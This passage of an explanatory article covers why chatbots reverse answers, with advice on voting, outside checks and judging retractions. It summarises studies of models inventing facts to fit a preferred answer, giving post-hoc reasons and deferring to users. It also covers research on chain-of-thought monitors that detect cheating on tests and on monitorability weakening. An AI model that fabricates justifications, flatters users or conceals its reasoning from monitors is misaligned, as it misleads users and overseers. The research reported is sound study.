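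Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number of times the wrong answer $a$ appears. If six runs are wrong, and four give 91 and two give 102, $C$ is 14/30, or about 47%. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the average rose from 38% to 51% on one set of mathematics problems and from 65% to 77% on multiple-choice science questions.

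The practical damage was small, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight runs were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers. In 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, this was never significantly better than a plain majority vote.

The gain from voting can be modest for a strong model. In Lorup's tests, a vote over four runs raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.5% to 88.3%. Lorup also found a procedure that takes less computation. It accepts a single run if the final answer matches the last two forced answers, and otherwise runs the question again. With Concise-9B, this procedure used a third fewer tokens than one that always started with two runs, and answered 1,979 of 2,310 questions correctly, compared with 1,984. Agreement between answers is more useful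 here than in a rule for stopping the reasoning early, because the model has already finished reasoning.

Voting cannot correct an error that most runs make, such as a memorised wrong answer. It also does little to reduce deference to the user if every run includes the user's objection.

### Checking against something outside the text

A model that rechecks its own work has to find the mistake before it can fix it. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024) describes a Google study that tested these two abilities separately. The best GPT model then available was only 52.9% accurate at locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, although the mistakes were simple and human labellers agreed on them almost perfectly.

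The researchers then supplied the location of the error. The model wrote eight new versions of the faulty step, the software picked one that differed from the original, and the model continued from there. This corrected more answers than it spoiled. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected fewer answers and spoiled more. Current models are much better than those in the study, but a check that shows where the error lies is still more useful than a general instruction to try again.

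Several kinds of outside check are available to an ordinary user:

- **Running code** avoids slips in arithmetic. A one-line program would have settled whether 47, 38 and 16 make 101 or 91. If the model misunderstood the question, though, its program may calculate the wrong thing perfectly.
- **Substituting the answer back** works for equations and many puzzles. In the triangle problem that led to answer thrashing, putting 24 into the equation gives −12, as required, while 48 gives −24. This catches a memorised wrong answer that every run might repeat, but not a mistake in setting up the equation.
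- **Consulting a source** suits questions of fact. The source must be good and current, since many websites still give the old height of Mount Bartle Frere.
- **Asking in a fresh conversation** removes the first answer, the retraction and any objection from the context. In the study of snowballing errors, GPT-4 rejected most of its own false justifications this way. The new question should mention neither answer, since either could sway the reply.

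Asking again in a fresh conversation is the weakest of these checks because the same model may repeat its error every time, as ChatGPT did with some of the business hypotheses.

### What to do when an answer changes

1. Write down both answers, and do not ask "are you sure?" in the same conversation.
2. If the model names a specific mistake, check that step yourself.
3. Test both answers with a calculation, a substitution or a reliable source. If one passes and the other fails, use the one that passes.
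4. If no such test is possible, ask the original question in about five fresh conversations, leaving out both answers and asking for the working before the answer.
5. Use the majority answer if it is clear. If the runs are split, or if a mistake would be costly, treat the question as open until you have found an outside check.

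## What a written retraction tells the reader

When a chatbot changes its answer and no outside check is possible, the reader has to choose one of the two answers or accept neither. The wording of the retraction is a poor guide, but the reader can start from how often reconsidering makes a correct answer wrong and how often it makes a wrong answer correct.

### Which answer to believe

In the earlier two-state example, a reopening spoils 5% of correct answers ($H$) and repairs 30% of wrong ones ($R$). Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are correct. If the model changes its answer and one of the two answers is right, the chance that it is the first one is

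$$P(\text{first right} \mid \text{changed}) = \frac{AH}{AH + (1-A)R}$$

Suppose the model reconsiders its answers to 1,000 questions, changing 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones and 30% of its wrong answers to correct ones. If it starts with 90% accuracy, it gets 45 correct answers wrong and corrects 30 wrong ones, so the first answer was right in 60% of these reversals. If it starts with 50% accuracy, it gets 25 wrong and corrects 150, so the first answer was right in only 14%. After the same apology, the first answer is therefore more likely to be right on easy questions, and the second on hard ones. At these rates, the two answers are equally likely to be right when initial accuracy is about 86%.

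A model can also replace one wrong answer with another. If it does this to 20% of its wrong answers, the chances are:

| First answers correct | Changed: first right | Changed: second right | Changed: neither right | Unchanged: answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 32% | 21% | 94% |
| 50% | 9% | 55% | 36% | 66% |

In both rows, an answer that the chatbot reconsidered and kept is more likely to be right than either the original answer or its replacement after a reversal. A reader can therefore infer more from a reversal about the question than about the answers. At least one of the two answers is wrong, and the question is worth checking against an outside source.

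In Zhang's counts, how often a reversal abandoned a correct first answer varied widely. The first answer was right in 57% of reversals when a 70-billion-parameter model reconsidered yes-or-no questions, but in only about 10% for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, where its initial accuracy was very low.

The rule about easy questions can fail for good reasoning models, which seem to lose few correct answers on such questions. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-0528's first stated answers were right more than 95% of the time, and its final answers were 3.2 percentage points more accurate. It replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on at most 1.6% of the problems, so it must have corrected at least three answers for every one it got wrong by changing. The final answer was therefore right in at least 75% of the reversals that involved a correct answer. When a strong reasoning model changes its answer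 to a mathematics problem, the later answer is usually more likely to be right.

Suppose a user's doubt raises $H$ to 20% but leaves $R$ at 30%, and the user objects to right and wrong answers equally often. The first answer is then right in 86% of reversals if initial accuracy is 90%, and in 40% if initial accuracy is 50%. Readers should therefore give a new answer less weight when they prompted it by asking "are you sure?" than when the model changed its answer unprompted.

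### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Most retractions come with a reason, such as a dropped carry or a misremembered date. The model may not have made that mistake, and even if it did, the mistake may not be why it changed its answer. A reader choosing between the two answers only needs to know whether the mistake is real, and can often check. Someone who wants to predict when the model will do the same thing again needs to know what caused the change, which is much harder to establish.

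*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote for opposite answers to the same question. Eight models answered 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and each question came with a document that gave a false answer. In one version, the context contained the model's own earlier answer, and the user then reported a source that contradicted it. In another, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Each time, the model wrote out its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

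In 71 cases on the obscure questions, a model accepted the false answer in one version and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata measured how similar in meaning the two pieces of reasoning were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Pairs with opposite answers averaged 0.784 and pairs with the same answer 0.817, while reasoning about unrelated questions averaged 0.140. Pairs with opposite answers were therefore 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer.

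In one pair, the question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document called him a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet in 1965 and also taught guitar. In one response it went along with the document, allowing that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician, while in the other it rejected the claim.

Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the text reflects the model's knowledge and only a small part reflects its decision. That seems right as a description, but it is weaker evidence that the stated reasons are false. Two honest accounts of the same man would share most of their facts, and a single "not" hardly changes a similarity score. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts. If a model changed its answer because the user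 cited a source, and wrote that it did, those phrases would have revealed it.

GPT-4o was the exception, with similarity 0.132 lower for opposite answers than for matching ones (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.188). In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o gave definite facts in one version, such as a birthplace in Norway, and said in the other that it had no specific knowledge. But this result comes from 12 pairs, and the other models had between 3 and 13 each. With so few pairs, the lack of a clear difference for the other seven models does not show that their reasoning stayed the same. The reversals also happened between two separate prompts, so the study does not directly test a model that reverses its answer within one reply.

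Models' ratings of their own confidence were somewhat informative. On obscure questions, models that gave a lower rating were more likely to accept the false answer, and they gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand, though this second link was very weak and explained only about 2% of the variation. Jeripity Venkata advises people to watch the confidence rather than the argument, but 91% of Gemini's ratings were the maximum of 5, so the advice is of little use with Gemini.

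### Different facts for different answers

In the Seki example, only the conclusion changed, but models can also change the facts they state. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this using ordinary questions with no hints or planted errors. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer has to be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

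In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. The same argument should have led it to say yes when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, but it again said no in 126 of 200 responses. In the response the paper reproduces, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense. In other pairs, models cited different release dates for the same film, depending on which answer the date had to support.

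The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question, and it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. When the researchers collected ten times as many responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer qualified, so some of these small numbers are noise.

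Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as post-hoc explanation of an answer the model already leans towards. They acknowledge that a different wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer. Their probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began, which favours the first interpretation without ruling out the second. In either case, a date that first appears in a retraction is worth checking, because the model may have produced it to fit the new answer.

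More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was slightly less faithful with a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens than with 1,024. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the lower limit, but invented reasons to answer yes or no under the higher one.

### Correct answers with faulty working

Even if a reader checks the reason for a retraction and finds the mistake in the first attempt, the first answer may still be right. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step.

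A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of organs of each type in a manatee, then asks for the total number of organs in the marsh. The program checks that the written solution defines each quantity before using it, uses exactly the quantities needed, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity asked for. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each marsh has 21 manatees. A solution that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the right total but fails the check.

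The researchers trained small models of 124 million parameters on correct solutions with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. On lengths seen in training, nearly all answers were right and nearly all solutions were valid. On the longest problems, accuracy was 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution. More than half of those invalid solutions had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily overlook.

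By these figures, at least 30% of the answers with invalid working were correct. Some of them were probably lucky, since all answers lie between 0 and 22 and a program that always answered zero would score about 15%. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial chatbot. But in a chatbot too, a real mistake in the working removes a reason to believe the answer without showing that the answer is wrong, so a model that withdraws an answer on finding such a mistake may be withdrawing a correct one.

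The same experiments show that written working can help a model without making sense as an argument. When the researchers scrambled the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training solutions, the model never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered 60.1% of the longest problems correctly, about as many as the model with clean training. But the content of the working clearly mattered on long problems. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on the longest problems fell to 27.8%. Models trained on problems paired with solutions to other problems still answered most short problems correctly, but only about 20% of those with 15 operations, compared with 98.8% after clean training.

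Puduppully and colleagues caution that the network may have done useful reasoning internally even when its written solution is invalid. They did not measure whether the text was a faithful record of the computation.

### When no retraction appears

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested whether a reply that reaches its answer without wavering should reassure a reader. Thirty-eight models answered 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. Each model answered each version five times at temperature 0. The table shows the results when the prompt also asked for a complete explanation.

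| | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Stability of the answer over five runs | 87.8% | 86.9% |

Across all versions, the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. It barely affected how well the answers followed from the reasoning or how often they changed between runs. On average, the models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. A reader who judged the replies by their coherence and stability would have seen almost no sign of the drop in accuracy.

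Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer from run to run, while reasoning models' answers varied. This gives some support to rerunning a question on a reasoning model and treating different answers as a warning.

Even within a single run, a reply with no retraction can look the same whether the model settled on its answer at the start or abandoned a correct one in its hidden reasoning.

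### What written reasoning is still good for

Written reasoning can still be useful. In Akimitsu's experiment, asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points, with or without the irrelevant passage.

Developers also read chains of thought to detect misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations in 24 settings to measure how well a second model, the monitor, can predict such properties of a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer, so the text tends to contain what the model used to reach that answer.

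Monitorability was very low, however, on a test of whether a monitor could recognise reasoning shaped by a wish to agree with the user. Deference is among the main causes of harmful retractions, so the reasoning may be least informative when a user's doubt prompted the retraction.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards helps somewhat, but mostly in the hidden reasoning, which users cannot see. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, monitors that read the new chain of thought improved more than monitors that read only the new answer. A result that Jeripity Venkata cites from Yüksel and colleagues (2026) is consistent with this. Across twelve reasoning models, the hidden reasoning acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the visible reply. A user who asks "why did you change your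 answer?" sees only the visible reply, which is the less informative of the two.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile. More recent work supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better base models to a greater ability to reason without writing anything down, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

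Training may be able to reverse part of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This made the reasoning and the output more consistent, and restored some monitorability to models that had lost it. In retractions, it would mainly reduce the cases in which the reasoning reaches one answer and the reply gives another, as in answer thrashing. It would not make either answer more likely to be true, because mistaken reasoning can still accurately predict a mistaken answer.

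### How people respond to explanations and contradictions

Readers do not weigh all this when they use a chatbot. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how 308 people in the United States used answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with Theta's help. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

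| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| with explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| with sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| with both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers that had no explanation or sources, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

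Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. In one, Theta stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. Their own accuracy was 30.3% and 16.7% respectively. The comparison covers 155 cases with inconsistent explanations and 461 with consistent ones. The contradictions came from only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

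Kim and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies can reduce excessive reliance on wrong answers. The effect is sizeable, but about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The study also had no inconsistent explanations of correct answers, so we can't tell whether contradictions help people distinguish wrong answers from correct ones or just make them doubt both. If contradictions lowered agreement with correct answers by the same 14 points, they would make people less accurate overall whenever the chatbot was right more than half the time.

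A visible retraction is a contradiction of this kind, though the experiment did not include one. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Some said they became less confident when it changed its answer and more confident when it repeated one. One participant, who wanted to know whether Tesla's first car debuted before Dropbox was founded, saw ChatGPT change the year of the debut from 2008 to 2006. The participant asked about the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the correct answer.

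Opening the sources had a similar benefit in the large experiment. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. Some of that gap may be because more careful people were more likely to open sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source.
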